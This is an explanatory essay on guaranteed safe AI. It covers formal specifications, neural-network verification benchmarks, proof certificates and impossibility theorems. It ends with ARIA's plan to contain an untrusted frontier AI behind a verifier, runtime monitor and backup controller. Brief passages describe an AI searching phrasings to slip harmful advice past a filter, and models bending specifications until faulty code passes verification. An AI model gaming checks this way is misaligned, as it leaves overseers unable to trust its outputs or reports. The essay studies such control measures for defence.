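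The ARIA programme's 2026 thesis mentions a variant that caps the probability of harm relative to what would happen if the AI did nothing. One way to write it is:

P(harm if the AI acts) − P(harm if it does nothing) ≤ δ

Measuring the risk an AI adds, compared with doing nothing, is useful when some risk exists anyway. If a region has a 2% chance of a blackout this winter, an AI that advises the grid's operators can't fairly be held to a total of 0.1%, but we can require that its advice add no more than 0.1 percentage points. "Doing nothing" is hard to define, though. If the AI replaces the operators, it means that nobody runs the grid, and almost any controller would look safe by comparison. A fairer comparison would be with the operators it replaced. Subtracting one total from another can also hide an AI that endangers one person while protecting someone else, because the total may not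 change.

### Reaching a goal without passing through danger

A useless system can often satisfy a specification that only forbids things. Ammann therefore suggests stating the task separately and combining it with the prohibitions in a reach-avoid problem, in which the AI must reach one set of states while avoiding another.

Suppose a storm brings down a power line and a town loses electricity. An AI has to restore the supply without overloading the lines that remain, since an overload could spread the blackout. If the specification only ruled out overloads, the AI could leave the town in the dark. The reach-avoid version is:

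P≥0.999 [ no overload U≤15 min power restored ]

U means "until". There must be at least a 99.9% probability that the town has power again within 15 minutes, with no line overloaded before then.

The AI proposes sending power through a neighbouring line at once. This would take two minutes, but the world model puts the chance of an overload at 0.5%, so the plan fails the check. The AI then proposes starting a reserve generator first. This takes ten minutes and has a 0.05% chance of failing in any way, so it passes. If the limit were five minutes, neither plan would pass, and a backup controller or a human operator would have to take over.

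Ammann points out that the set to avoid can consist of the states from which a simple backup controller could no longer recover, which are often easier to define than safety itself.

### Where specifications are routine, and where they fail

Engineers who design automatic controllers routinely write specifications, such as the following two, whose meanings nobody disputes. For collision avoidance, a robot must stay more than some minimum distance from any obstacle. For access control, a computer may open a session for a user only after someone has presented that user's valid credentials.

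Writing a specification for a whole system can be easier than writing one for its parts. We can specify that a self-driving car never hits a pedestrian, but nobody can fully specify a correct pedestrian detector, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe "rulebooks" for self-driving cars, which rank the rules so that, for example, avoiding a collision could take priority over staying in lane.

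A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder to specify. Whether it is harmful to tell someone to stop taking a drug depends on their illness, their other drugs and what they do next, so the specification would need an extremely detailed world model. We could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then we would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about borderline cases, such as blunt advice that ends a bad marriage.

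### Goodhart's law

When people can't define what they care about, they usually measure something close to it. Developers might train a filter to score answers for harmfulness and require every answer to score below some limit. The score may match human judgement well on ordinary answers but stop matching it once an AI searches for answers that pass. This is an example of Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

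Suppose the filter misses one harmful answer in 10,000, and users love a certain kind of dangerous diet advice. If the AI tries 100,000 ways of phrasing that advice, looking for one that users will like and the filter will pass, on average it will find about ten. The filter is no worse than before, but the AI is now selecting the answers that the filter wrongly passes.

A threshold only partly solves this. The AI still has a task to perform, and its best plan may depend on an error in the specification, just as it may depend on an error in a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate if the AI is good at planning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly warns that subtle errors can lead to unacceptable results even when the AI serves one person whose preferences are clear and never change.

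Learning the specification from people's behaviour also has problems. Someone who always takes the stairs may like exercise or may be afraid of lifts, and we can't find out which by watching them take the stairs more times. Dalrymple and colleagues report that most sources of data leave this kind of ambiguity, even in unlimited amounts, and that the learned specification is usually unreadable. A more cautious approach is to require something stronger than safety, such as that the AI has no incentive to influence the outside world, but this also rules out much useful work.

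### Harmless actions and unknown faults

The hardest objection to specifications came from a commenter on Dickson's essay who strongly supports proof-carrying code. The commenter accepts that we can prove a program will never run two motors in opposite directions, and that we could eventually prove it does everything its designers intended and nothing else. But suppose the program is connected to the internet, where a certain sequence of requests, each harmless on its own, triggers an undiscovered fault in an old database server. The commenter asks how we would specify that the program never sends such a sequence.

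A program forbidden to affect anything would be useless, so the specification has to allow some effects and distinguish the harmful ones from the harmless. That would require knowing every way in which every other system can break. The commenter adds that this is the easy case, because software, unlike living things, behaves in exactly repeatable ways.

Ammann would address such worries by keeping specifications bounded and specific to a context. A grid controller might be able to send twelve kinds of command to forty substations and no commands to any other system. It can't trigger the fault in the database server because it can't reach the server. The specification then lists what is permitted, so nobody has to list everything dangerous. The substations may have unknown faults too, but with only forty of them, engineers can test them or verify their software. Omohundro would go further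 and verify the infrastructure itself, so that no sequence of requests could break the database server, whoever sent them.

This is a good answer for the grid controller. For an AI agent that browses the web, writes emails and runs code on other people's machines, it amounts to conceding the objection, at least until someone has verified most of the systems the agent can reach.

Ammann suggests using AI assistants to look for gaps in specifications, as well as in world models, by searching for surprising cases that a draft permits. An operator might learn that the rules allow the controller to restore power to a town by cutting off its hospital. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI produce cases where two draft specifications disagree, so that people can choose between them. These methods should catch many mistakes, because people recognise a bad outcome more easily than a bad formula.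 But they can't find a fault in a server that the world model doesn't include, and failing to find a bad case doesn't prove that none exists.

### How often do AI-written specifications miss the point?

If AI is going to write millions of proofs, people will want it to write the specifications as well. According to Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, the main obstacle is that software engineers can test a program against its specification, but they can test the specification only against what the user wanted, which is in the user's head.

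Even a simple request can be ambiguous. If someone asks a program to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, they might want to keep one copy of each number (1, 2, 3, 4) or remove every number that repeats (1, 3, 4). Either version can be specified and proved, including the one the person didn't want.

Experts also miss errors in specifications. Lahiri describes a specification GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements common to two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and the result to contain no duplicates. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but a program that always returned an empty list would pass verification. An automated check exposed the error by replacing correct outputs with wrong ones and testing whether the specification rejected them.

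Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, used a similar method on a larger scale. They collected nearly 15,000 specifications of Java programs that a verifier had accepted. Language models wrote about 95% of them, and older automatic tools produced the rest. Of these specifications, 22.7% set no condition on the program's output, and only 35.6% both held on most correct runs and rejected most wrong outputs. Coding agents that received this kind of feedback while they worked produced adequate specifications for more tasks.

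An unfaithful specification is more worrying when the program itself is wrong, since verification is meant to catch such programs. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, asked three language models to write specifications for 903 faulty programs from programming contests. The models received the programs and the original problem statements, but were not told that the programs were faulty. Each model produced a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the programs.

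Most of the failures were fairly harmless, because the specification was invalid or the program failed verification for some other reason. But the best model, GPT-5.5, wrote 33 specifications that faulty programs passed, and in 27 of these it had copied the program's mistake into the specification. Repeated feedback from the verifier raised the overall success rate only from 25% to 29%. One reason may be that the feedback encourages a model to change its specification until the program passes.

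These numbers probably understate what AI can do now. Wang and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning, and their automatic check couldn't classify about 300 of GPT-5.5's specifications, some of which may have been right. *CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that the best of 15 models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, wrote adequate specifications for just 20.2% of tasks in large codebases, but that model is now well behind the frontier. The models were also worse at writing specifications than at writing code, and it is less clear that newer models will close this gap. Contest problems are also unusually precise, unlike a request to keep patients safe.

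Lahiri's preferred remedy is to ask the user about examples. A tool called TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds an input for which they produce different outputs, and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The method depends on the user knowing the right answer. A specification for a power grid affects millions of people, who may want different things.

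### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

We can't prove whether the limit in a specification should be one in a thousand or one in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to set such limits, and suggest expressing them as a societal risk curve, which shows how often people will tolerate accidents of each size. For example, a country might accept an accident once in 10,000 years if it kills ten or more people, but only once in 100 million years if it kills a thousand or more.

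To turn the curve into a specification, someone has to divide the allowance among AI systems. If a thousand systems could each cause the smaller kind of accident, each may cause one only once in ten million years. If the number of systems doubles, each system's share halves. A developer can't work this out alone, so a regulator would probably have to do it.

Some safety researchers reject the idea of an allowance. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) defines safety as avoiding losses in all foreseen conditions, and aims to eliminate them rather than keep their probability tolerably low. This is a useful warning, because a cap lets developers leave a known danger in place if it is rare enough, and an AI may use up the whole allowance to do its task slightly better. But a grid operator can't eliminate storms, so a sensible specification might rule out the dangers that engineers know how to remove and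 cap the risk from the rest.

People also disagree about the cap. Suppose five residents would accept yearly risks of one in 1,000, one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million. The average is about one in 2,400, the median is one in 10,000 and the strictest is one in a million, so the choice of rule can change the cap by a factor of more than 400. Residents could shift the average by exaggerating, and using the strictest limit gives everyone a veto. The median is harder to shift this way, but it can fail to reflect the views of a minority who face most of the danger. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that such rules encode different moral priorities, and recommends that researchers report who set a safety limit and whether it affects some groups more than others.

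ARIA funds research on these questions. The social side of its programme has six teams. One, led by Markus Brill at the University of Warwick, studies how to combine people's safety preferences using social choice theory, the mathematics of voting. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), a paper on collective consent, came out of that project. Another team, led by Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation, works on specifications drawn from public deliberation. The programme's thesis also calls for bargaining methods that work when people's attitudes to risk are only partly known.

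A vote on the number would not settle what it measures. If the specification caps only expected deaths across a country, an AI can satisfy it by concentrating nearly all the danger in one town.

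## Proving that a system meets its specification

Suppose a power company has a world model of its grid and a specification that caps the chance of a blackout. A verifier must still establish that the company's AI controller meets the specification. The difficulty depends mostly on the kind of system. Engineers can prove a good deal about small controllers and carefully written software, much less about neural networks, and almost nothing so far about a large language model as a whole.

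### Eleven levels of verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10 by how much assurance they give. Level 0 gives no quantitative assurance, and levels 1 to 5 are kinds of testing. At level 1, engineers try whatever tests occur to them. At level 2, they use a standard set, so outsiders can compare systems. A level 3 tool randomly fills in a template such as "line A fails at hour B while demand is C". A level 4 tool chooses each new input based on how the system responded to earlier ones, and a level 5 tool also examines the system's internals to find states that no test has triggered yet.

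A level 6 tool samples inputs in a way that would cover every possible input if it ran forever. A level 7 tool does the same but starts where engineers most expect trouble. Full coverage can take too long to be practical. If a controller reads a single 64-bit number and we test a billion values a second, covering them all takes about 585 years. Until then, neither level provides a figure for what the tests may have missed.

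At level 8, the tool comes with a formula for how much it has covered so far. At level 9, it gives a sound bound, meaning the true probability of failure, relative to the world model, is no higher than the stated number. A formal proof that failure is impossible is the special case where that number is zero. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read and check.

Dalrymple and colleagues count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees, because only these levels produce a figure that people can rely on after a finite amount of work. Level 8 still seems much weaker than the other two, because even if a tool has covered 99% of the inputs, an attacker can choose one of the rest. Level 10 adds little to level 9 when a small trusted program can check the proof, as the paper notes. The paper's definition of guaranteed safe AI is also looser than this cutoff, since it admits estimates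 that become accurate only in the limit.

Engineers usually split a system into parts, specify the properties of each part that the others depend on, and prove those properties separately. For the water tank, one proof might show that the sensor's reading is always within 1 unit of the true level, and another that the controller stops the pump whenever the reading reaches 95. Together with a limit on how fast the pump works, these properties rule out an overflow. The method is harder to apply when one of the parts is a neural network, because often nobody can say exactly what properties the network should have.

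### How to put bounds on a neural network

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. In many networks, each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. To prove something about every input in a range, verification tools use bound propagation, which passes the whole range through the network layer by layer.

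For example, a tiny network might have one input x between −1 and 1. One neuron computes max(0, x), another computes max(0, −x), and the output is their sum. We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so adding these ranges only shows that the sum lies between 0 and 2, and the proof fails. The property is still true, because at least one neuron is always 0 and the sum therefore never exceeds 1. The proof fails because it bounds each neuron separately and ignores that both depend on the same x.

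Better tools keep track of this by bounding each neuron with a straight line. Over the whole range, the first neuron is at most (x + 1)/2 and the second is at most (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1, so the output can't exceed 1 and the proof succeeds.

When the straight lines are still too loose, the tool splits the problem into cases. Here it could treat negative and positive x separately, and in each half one of the neurons would always output zero. Splitting always works eventually for networks of this kind, but each split can double the number of cases. Fifty undecided neurons could mean 2⁵⁰ cases, or about a thousand trillion. Much of the research in this field aims to reduce the number of splits needed.

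### What the tools can prove

Researchers compare these tools in a yearly competition, most recently in July 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The tool has to prove the property or find an input that violates it, and it loses fifteen times as many points for a wrong answer as it earns for a right one. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%. The table shows its results on some of these tasks. "Solved" includes cases where it found a violation.

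| Network | Parameters | Property | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller | 275 | The controller is stable within a region | 80 of 80 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Turn advice obeys set rules | 186 of 186 |
| Power-grid optimiser | 4,000 to 680,000 | Proposed settings nearly satisfy the grid's limits | 68 of 69 |
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | Small pixel changes don't alter the label | 18 of 18 |
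| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small pixel changes don't alter the label | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Small pixel changes don't alter the label | 123 of 200 |

The original proofs for the aircraft networks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 tasks with a limit of about two minutes per task.

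A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the table has about two thousand times as many parameters as the transformers, but its tasks were easier, partly because some of them allow only a single pixel to change. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, combine their inputs in more complicated ways, which makes the bounds looser. The transformers in the table have two or three layers, and the property allows each pixel to change by one brightness step out of 255.

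Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of these transformer tasks. This result deserves some suspicion because the organisers had removed nearly all cases with a known violation from that benchmark, so a tool that wrongly answered "proved" would seldom be caught. The judges also penalised ACT for ten answers on other benchmarks.

The properties are also modest. A proof that small pixel changes don't alter a label doesn't show that the label is right or safe to act on. The competition's tasks that come closest to testing a chatbot are a set of 1,080 about classifying sentences, some of which are requests for medical advice. The best tools solved all 1,080, but 662 of them by finding a violation. The network they examined has about 4,000 parameters and reads 30 numbers. A separate language model turns each sentence into numbers, and the proofs don't cover that model.

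People also cannot check these proofs with the kind of small trusted program described earlier. When a tool reports "proved", users mostly have to trust it, even though it is a large program with bugs of its own. The judges penalised eight of the thirteen tools at least once, including the winner. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring tools to produce checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

Rounding is another problem, because most of the tools assume exact real numbers, while computers round the result of nearly every operation. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that conclusions based on this simplification are "completely irrelevant". That seems too strong when a property holds by a wide margin, since engineers can allow for rounding error. But *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) also concludes that existing techniques can't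 certify the software that runs a network. The largest networks in its test collection have 170,000 parameters.

### Can interpretability make large models provable?

Hatfield-Dodds mainly objects that language models are too large to verify. Even a very small one has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, which supports this objection. A more basic problem is that nobody has a formal property that would define "safe" for a language model.

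Understanding a network before trying to prove anything about it might help get round the size problem. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm a network has learned. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how a "compact proof" turns such an explanation into a guarantee. A verifier program takes the network's weights and the explanation, and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. A better explanation should give a higher bound, a shorter computation or both.

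Suppose a network reads four numbers between 0 and 63 and has to return the largest. Running it on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, would give its exact accuracy. If we understand how the network compares numbers, we might check each pair instead, which takes only 4,096 comparisons. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues tried this kind of approach on one-layer transformers that find the largest number, and obtained shorter proofs. But explanations never account for everything in a network, so the proof has to assume that the unexplained parts cause as much error as possible, and these worst-case errors compound.

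In deep networks, the error bound can grow quickly with the number of layers. Suppose we replace each layer with a simplified version that introduces an error of at most 0.001. If no layer magnifies the errors it receives, the total error after 22 layers is at most 0.022. If each layer can double them, the bound is 0.001 × (2²² − 1), or more than 4,000, which is too large to be useful even if the real error is tiny.

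*BlockCert* (2025) applies a formula of this kind to TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, and checks the mathematics in Lean. But it measures the errors on sampled inputs and can't prove that the layers don't magnify them. The result therefore depends on assumptions about the errors and the layers, and the paper explicitly says that it gives no guarantee for all inputs. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove narrower statements about transformers, such as that the parts of an input that a model attends to most stay the same under small changes.

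Compact proofs are also laborious, because researchers have had to write each one by hand for one model and one task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to construct one from a crosscoder, a tool that automatically extracts the features a network uses, but so far this works only "in principle". These papers make it plausible that understanding a network helps with proofs about it, but they fall far short of proving what a language model will do.

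### Replacing the network with code

If the network is too hard to verify, developers could use it to produce ordinary code, then verify and deploy that code instead. Dalrymple and colleagues describe two ways to get the code. An AI can write it directly, or interpretability tools can extract the algorithm a network has learned and rewrite it as code, as Tegmark's team did with binary addition.

Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours verified software but doubts that it can replace machine learning, because explicit code won't outperform neural networks at the tasks networks are best at, such as recognising a face or holding a conversation. Companies that insist on code will therefore lose to competitors that use networks. Some tasks will always be left to networks, and someone will still have to deal with the risks.

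This seems right about perception and language, where people have tried and failed for decades to write explicit rules. It is less convincing for tasks like scheduling trains or controlling a valve, where the final algorithm may be simple even if finding it is hard. Developers can also combine the two, using a network to recognise objects and verified code to decide how close a car may drive to them, though the proof then covers only the code's decision.

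### Certificates for controllers

Controllers are often simple enough to verify, but they operate in environments that involve chance, so a useful proof has to put an upper limit on the probability of failure. Engineers can do this with a certificate, a function that gives each state a number reflecting how close the system is to failure.

Suppose a battery's temperature is on a scale from 0 to 20 and starts at 10. At each step it rises by one with probability 1/3 or falls by one with probability 2/3. At 0 the battery shuts down safely, and at 20 it catches fire. We use the certificate B(x) = 2^(x−20), which equals 1 at 20 and is never negative. From any temperature x between 1 and 19, the average value of B after one more step is:

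(1/3) · 2^(x+1−20) + (2/3) · 2^(x−1−20) = (2/3 + 1/3) · 2^(x−20) = B(x)

B's average over all possible runs therefore stays at its starting value, B(10) = 2⁻¹⁰, or 1/1024, however long the battery runs. Each run that ends in a fire counts as 1 in this average, and no run counts as less than zero. So at most one run in 1,024 can end in a fire, about 0.1%. The exact probability is 1/1025, so the certificate's bound is very close to it.

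The verifier had to check one equation for 19 temperatures, without simulating any runs, and the result holds for runs of any length. The certificate can come from an untrusted source, such as a neural network, because a bad one fails the check.

The competition included tasks of this kind. In one set, researchers had trained networks as certificates for nine common control problems, and the tools had to check the conditions over the whole range of states. The winning tool settled all 12 tasks and showed that the certificate was wrong in six of them. These systems have two to six state variables, while a national grid has many thousands. A proof also depends on the world model. For the quadrotor in the table, the designers replaced the real equations of flight with a small network trained to approximate them, so the proof is about the approximation.

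The battery proof depends just as heavily on its model. If the temperature really rises with probability 0.4 instead of 1/3, B grows by 10% on average at each step and the certificate fails. The true chance of a fire is then about 1.7%, more than 17 times the proved limit. If engineers know only that the probability is at most 0.4, they can use B(x) = 1.5^(x−20), which doesn't rise on average for any probability in that range. This more cautious model gives a weaker guarantee, with a limit of 1.5⁻¹⁰, or about 1.7%, but the guarantee still holds if the true probability is 0.4.

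### Verified software: seL4 and HACMS

The best-known proof about real software concerns seL4, a kernel that controls which programs on a computer may use its memory and devices. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the kernel's code does only what its specification allows. This rules out classes of bugs such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Verification uncovered 144 bugs in the code, after testing and other checks had found 16.

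The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C code, and its proof has about 200,000 lines. Writing the kernel took roughly two person-years, and the proof took about 20, including nine spent on tools and methods that others could reuse. Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar kernel and its proof would take about eight person-years the second time. A commercial operating system has tens of millions of lines of code, so nobody could verify one by hand at a similar rate.

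The proof also had to assume that the hardware and a few hundred lines of low-level code, among other things, work correctly. In 2018 researchers revealed Spectre, an attack that steals secrets by exploiting how modern processors guess what a program will do next. A proof that a kernel's code follows its specification doesn't rule out this attack, because the proof's model of the processor doesn't include the guessing.

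DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested whether proofs of this kind would stop real attackers. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme began in 2012 and ran for about five years. One of its test vehicles was Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. The engineers verified only part of its software. They ran seL4 on the onboard computer, rebuilt the most critical parts with verified or specially designed tools, and confined the remaining software to compartments. Professional hackers had six weeks and full access to one compartment, but they couldn't break out of it or take control of the helicopter.

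This is good evidence that a small verified core can protect a much larger unverified system. It is weaker evidence that the protection would hold against opponents more capable than those hackers. The result also concerns only who controls the helicopter and doesn't show that it flies safely.

### Proofs written by AI

If verification is expensive mainly because it needs expert labour, AI could make it practical in more cases. The success rates that Tegmark reported, from 82% in Dafny to 27% in Lean, come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which also explains why they differed so much. Dafny lets programs use whole numbers of any size. Verus, the Rust tool, requires the AI to handle the limited range of numbers on a real machine, and therefore the overflow that spoiled the sum in the first example of formal verification above. The models had been trained in Lean mostly on mathematics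 rather than programs. On one set of Lean tasks based on a popular numerical library, all the models together solved only 7.6%.

Those models are now several generations old, and AI systems have since produced much more advanced machine-checked proofs. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, October 2026) reports that the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof was in Lean a day after the models found it. In November, Anthropic published results about lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. An internal Claude model found the results, and their proofs are also machine-checked in Lean, according to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (The Record, December 2026).

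These results show that AI can do the most difficult intellectual part of verification, which is finding long, original proofs, and can write them in a form a small program can check. They don't show that it can verify any given piece of software. Mathematicians had stated the local smoothing conjecture precisely decades earlier, while a software proof may need thousands of definitions specific to one program and machine. Disproving a conjecture also settles it, but much existing software doesn't meet its specification, and someone has to repair it before a proof that it does can exist. Even the proofs about cryptography concern mathematical schemes, and a programmer can still implement a secure scheme badly.

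AI can also write the verification tools. Two people at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck over two months using the coding agent Claude Code. It came second in the 2026 competition for verifying neural networks, solving 3,108 tasks in the main track, only 56 fewer than the winner, with no penalties. But our reason for trusting its answers is that it did well in tests, and proofs were supposed to give us better evidence than tests do.

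Dalrymple and colleagues had hoped to get this work from a more limited AI. It would read only mathematics and computer science, and could act only by sending statements to a proof checker, so it would learn little about people or how to influence them. It would learn to translate informal mathematics into formal statements and prove them, and each checked proof would become training material for the next round. The Claude model behind the cryptography results belongs to a general-purpose family. A checker still makes its proofs safe to accept, but the model isn't confined as this plan intended.

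### Will AI's help come too late?

Dickson predicted that AI's help with modelling and specification would come too late. The prediction wasn't about finding proofs, so the mathematics of 2026 doesn't refute it. Experts have spent millions of hours on physics, biology and brain scanning without producing the models that proofs about the physical world would need. Dickson reasoned that an AI at the level of a human expert would only add more experts.

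Whether more experts help depends on why the work is slow. The seL4 proof was slow because it took 20 person-years of skilled labour, which AI could supply in abundance. Models of how a new virus affects people are slow to build because scientists have to run experiments, which extra reasoning can only partly replace. Dickson's forecast therefore looks too pessimistic about software, including the software that runs power plants and banks, but may well hold for biology and human behaviour. Specifications are in between. AI can draft them quickly, but Wang and colleagues found that it sometimes copies a program's mistakes into them.

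"Too late" also depends on what attackers can do in the meantime. An AI that can reason about code well enough to verify it can probably also find flaws in it, and an attacker needs only one. Defenders have to rewrite systems, prove them correct and persuade their owners to install them, which can take years even if the proofs take days. A fair test of Dickson's claim would be to have AI verify a system as large as seL4, then measure how long deployment takes.

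### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Rice's theorem of 1953 applies to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. It states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. Critics who argue that verification has been proved impossible, and that no amount of AI help will matter, usually mean this theorem.

To see why, suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever open a certain valve. Take any program M that doesn't open the valve itself, and write a new program that runs M and then opens the valve. The new program opens the valve exactly when M finishes, so we could use the checker to determine whether M finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program, so the checker can't exist.

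In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) apply this reasoning to a containment program that simulates a superintelligent AI and its surroundings, and stops the AI if it is going to harm people. An AI that can run any program could run one that does harm only after some other computation finishes. The containment program would have to determine whether that computation ever finishes, which is again Turing's problem.

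These theorems make the strong assumptions that the program can be anything, that its memory is unlimited, and that the checker always answers yes or no and is never wrong. If the checker can also answer "don't know", the contradiction disappears. It can then reject the valve program because it can't determine what M will do, even though the program may be harmless. Proof-carrying code works this way, since the kernel rejects any program that arrives without a valid proof.

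Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once, even if it is allowed to say "don't know". They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, and trusted if people assume that it is safe. They call it an AGI if it has some chance of solving any problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

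The proof uses a program G that gives the AI system the question of whether G will finish. G runs forever if the system answers yes, and finishes at once if it gives any other answer. A system that never makes false claims can't answer yes, so G finishes. Anyone who assumes that the system is safe can therefore prove that G finishes, but the system can never give that answer.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for systems that give well-calibrated probabilities, and they acknowledge that looser definitions of safety may still be useful in practice. Their definition of safety concerns whether a system's statements are true, not whether it causes harm. The only problem their proof shows the system must fail to solve is one designed to contradict it, so a verifier loses very little by declining to approve G. The theorem refutes the claim that one trusted verifier could match people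 on every problem, but guaranteed safe AI doesn't depend on that claim.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the broadest claim, in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. The paper assumes that a genuine AGI can compute anything a computer can, and can rewrite itself without restriction. Besides applying Rice's theorem, it proves that no algorithm can tell in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it next changes itself. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only narrow AI, which has stopped changing what it does, can have a lasting certificate of safety.

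The paper concedes that a single fixed, finite system can be checked in principle by examining all its states. Melo and colleagues argued in 2025 that this solves the problem if developers build only machines certain to halt. Gumbau Mezquita replies that checking one machine doesn't establish anything about all possible machines, and that even one machine may have too many states to examine. Chess, for example, is finite but has about 10⁴⁴ positions. The number of states is a serious practical difficulty, but the impossibility of checking all machines matters only if the AI can turn itself into any machine, which developers don't have to allow.

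Another of the paper's theorems is that for any verifier that checks a system's behaviour on a limited set of inputs, there is a system that behaves well on those inputs and badly on others. This is a sound argument against relying on tests, but the paper wrongly extends it to every verifier that finishes in finite time. A verifier can analyse a program's code as well as its behaviour, and a finite proof can cover infinitely many inputs. For example, the induction proof of the formula for the sum from 1 to n covers every n in a few lines.

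The paper also argues that a supervisor able to check an AGI must itself be an AGI, which would then need its own supervisor. But the supervisor doesn't need to be an AGI when the AGI being checked has to supply the proof. The Metamath checker, for example, is a tiny program that can check a proof no person or equally small program could have found.

So developers can avoid these theorems by building systems that are easy to verify and refusing to run the rest. Linux already does this for small programs that users load into its kernel. Before a program runs, an automatic checker rejects it unless the checker can show that the program will finish and stay within its permitted memory. The checker also rejects some harmless programs, which programmers then rewrite more simply. An AI that modifies itself could face the same rule, with each change taking effect only after it passes a check. Gumbau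 Mezquita accepts that this is possible but points out that the AI would lose every safe change whose proof is too long to find or check, and would have to wait while each check ran.

Researchers can already measure part of the accuracy that neural networks lose when they are trained to make proofs easier. Six of the image classifiers in the 2026 competition were trained this way. The most accurate of them labelled 85% of a standard set of small pictures correctly, compared with well over 95% for ordinary networks. α,β-CROWN could prove for only 60% of the pictures that the label was right and would stay right if every pixel changed by up to two brightness steps. When the limit was eight steps, the network that did best on proofs labelled 57% of the pictures correctly, and the tool could prove that the label was right and would stay right for 35%.

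## Running an untrusted AI behind a verifier: the UK's Safeguarded AI programme

Developers who can't verify a powerful AI system can still use it to produce something simpler, such as a small controller or a plan for the next hour, and verify that instead. A gatekeeper lets only verified outputs through. ARIA committed £59 million to a programme based on this idea, but has since dropped the parts that would have tested it on physical systems.

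### The workflow, step by step

Suppose a regional electricity grid operator wants an AI to match supply to demand from minute to minute. An AI might do this more cheaply than existing methods, especially as batteries and solar panels complicate the task, but the operator can't risk a blackout. In the programme's 2024 thesis, Dalrymple suggested this task, known as grid balancing, as an early demonstration.

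Engineers and AI assistants first write the world model and the specification. The world model describes how power flows through the lines, how fast each generator can change its output and how much demand may vary. People review every change the assistants propose before it enters a shared record, much as programmers review each other's code. Dalrymple would limit the assistants to roughly human-level ability at this stage, presumably because a more capable AI could slip an error past the reviewers.

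A much more capable AI, running in isolation, then trains a small controller for the grid and searches for a proof certificate. This AI can be strongly superhuman, since nobody has to trust it. The certificate must prove that P(unsafe outcome | C) ≤ p for every situation C in an agreed set I, however unlikely C is, where p is the highest acceptable risk.

Next, a small verified program checks the certificate. If the proof fails, the AI may get back a counterexample, such as a cold evening on which a line overloads, which it can use to train a better controller. If the proof is valid, people still decide whether to deploy the controller. Dalrymple wanted representatives of the people affected to weigh its benefits against the proved risk.

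The operator therefore never installs the AI that did the difficult work. In a June 2025 call for proposals, ARIA described a secure facility in which frontier AI stays contained while it produces narrower applications with guarantees. This is much safer than connecting the frontier AI to the grid, but the controller can't use that AI's intelligence when something unexpected happens.

After deployment, a monitor compares sensor readings with the assumptions behind the proof. Suppose one assumption is that demand rises by no more than 50 megawatts a minute, and the monitor measures 60. The proof no longer applies, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. A backup controller designed only to keep the grid stable, not to save money, then takes over.

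Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the world model being accurate, and the monitor checks part of that condition. Hatfield-Dodds overlooked this in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which called monitoring an excellent idea but said it would be pointless if people believed they had a guarantee. The monitor can only catch errors that show up in its readings, and it has to catch them while the backup can still help.

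### Checking only that the backup can recover

Proving that a clever controller will always behave safely can be very hard. The black-box simplex architecture needs a much easier proof. It pairs the AI controller with a simple backup, and before each action the verifier checks only that the backup could still bring the system to safety afterwards. The verifier doesn't examine how the AI chose the action or what the AI plans to do later.

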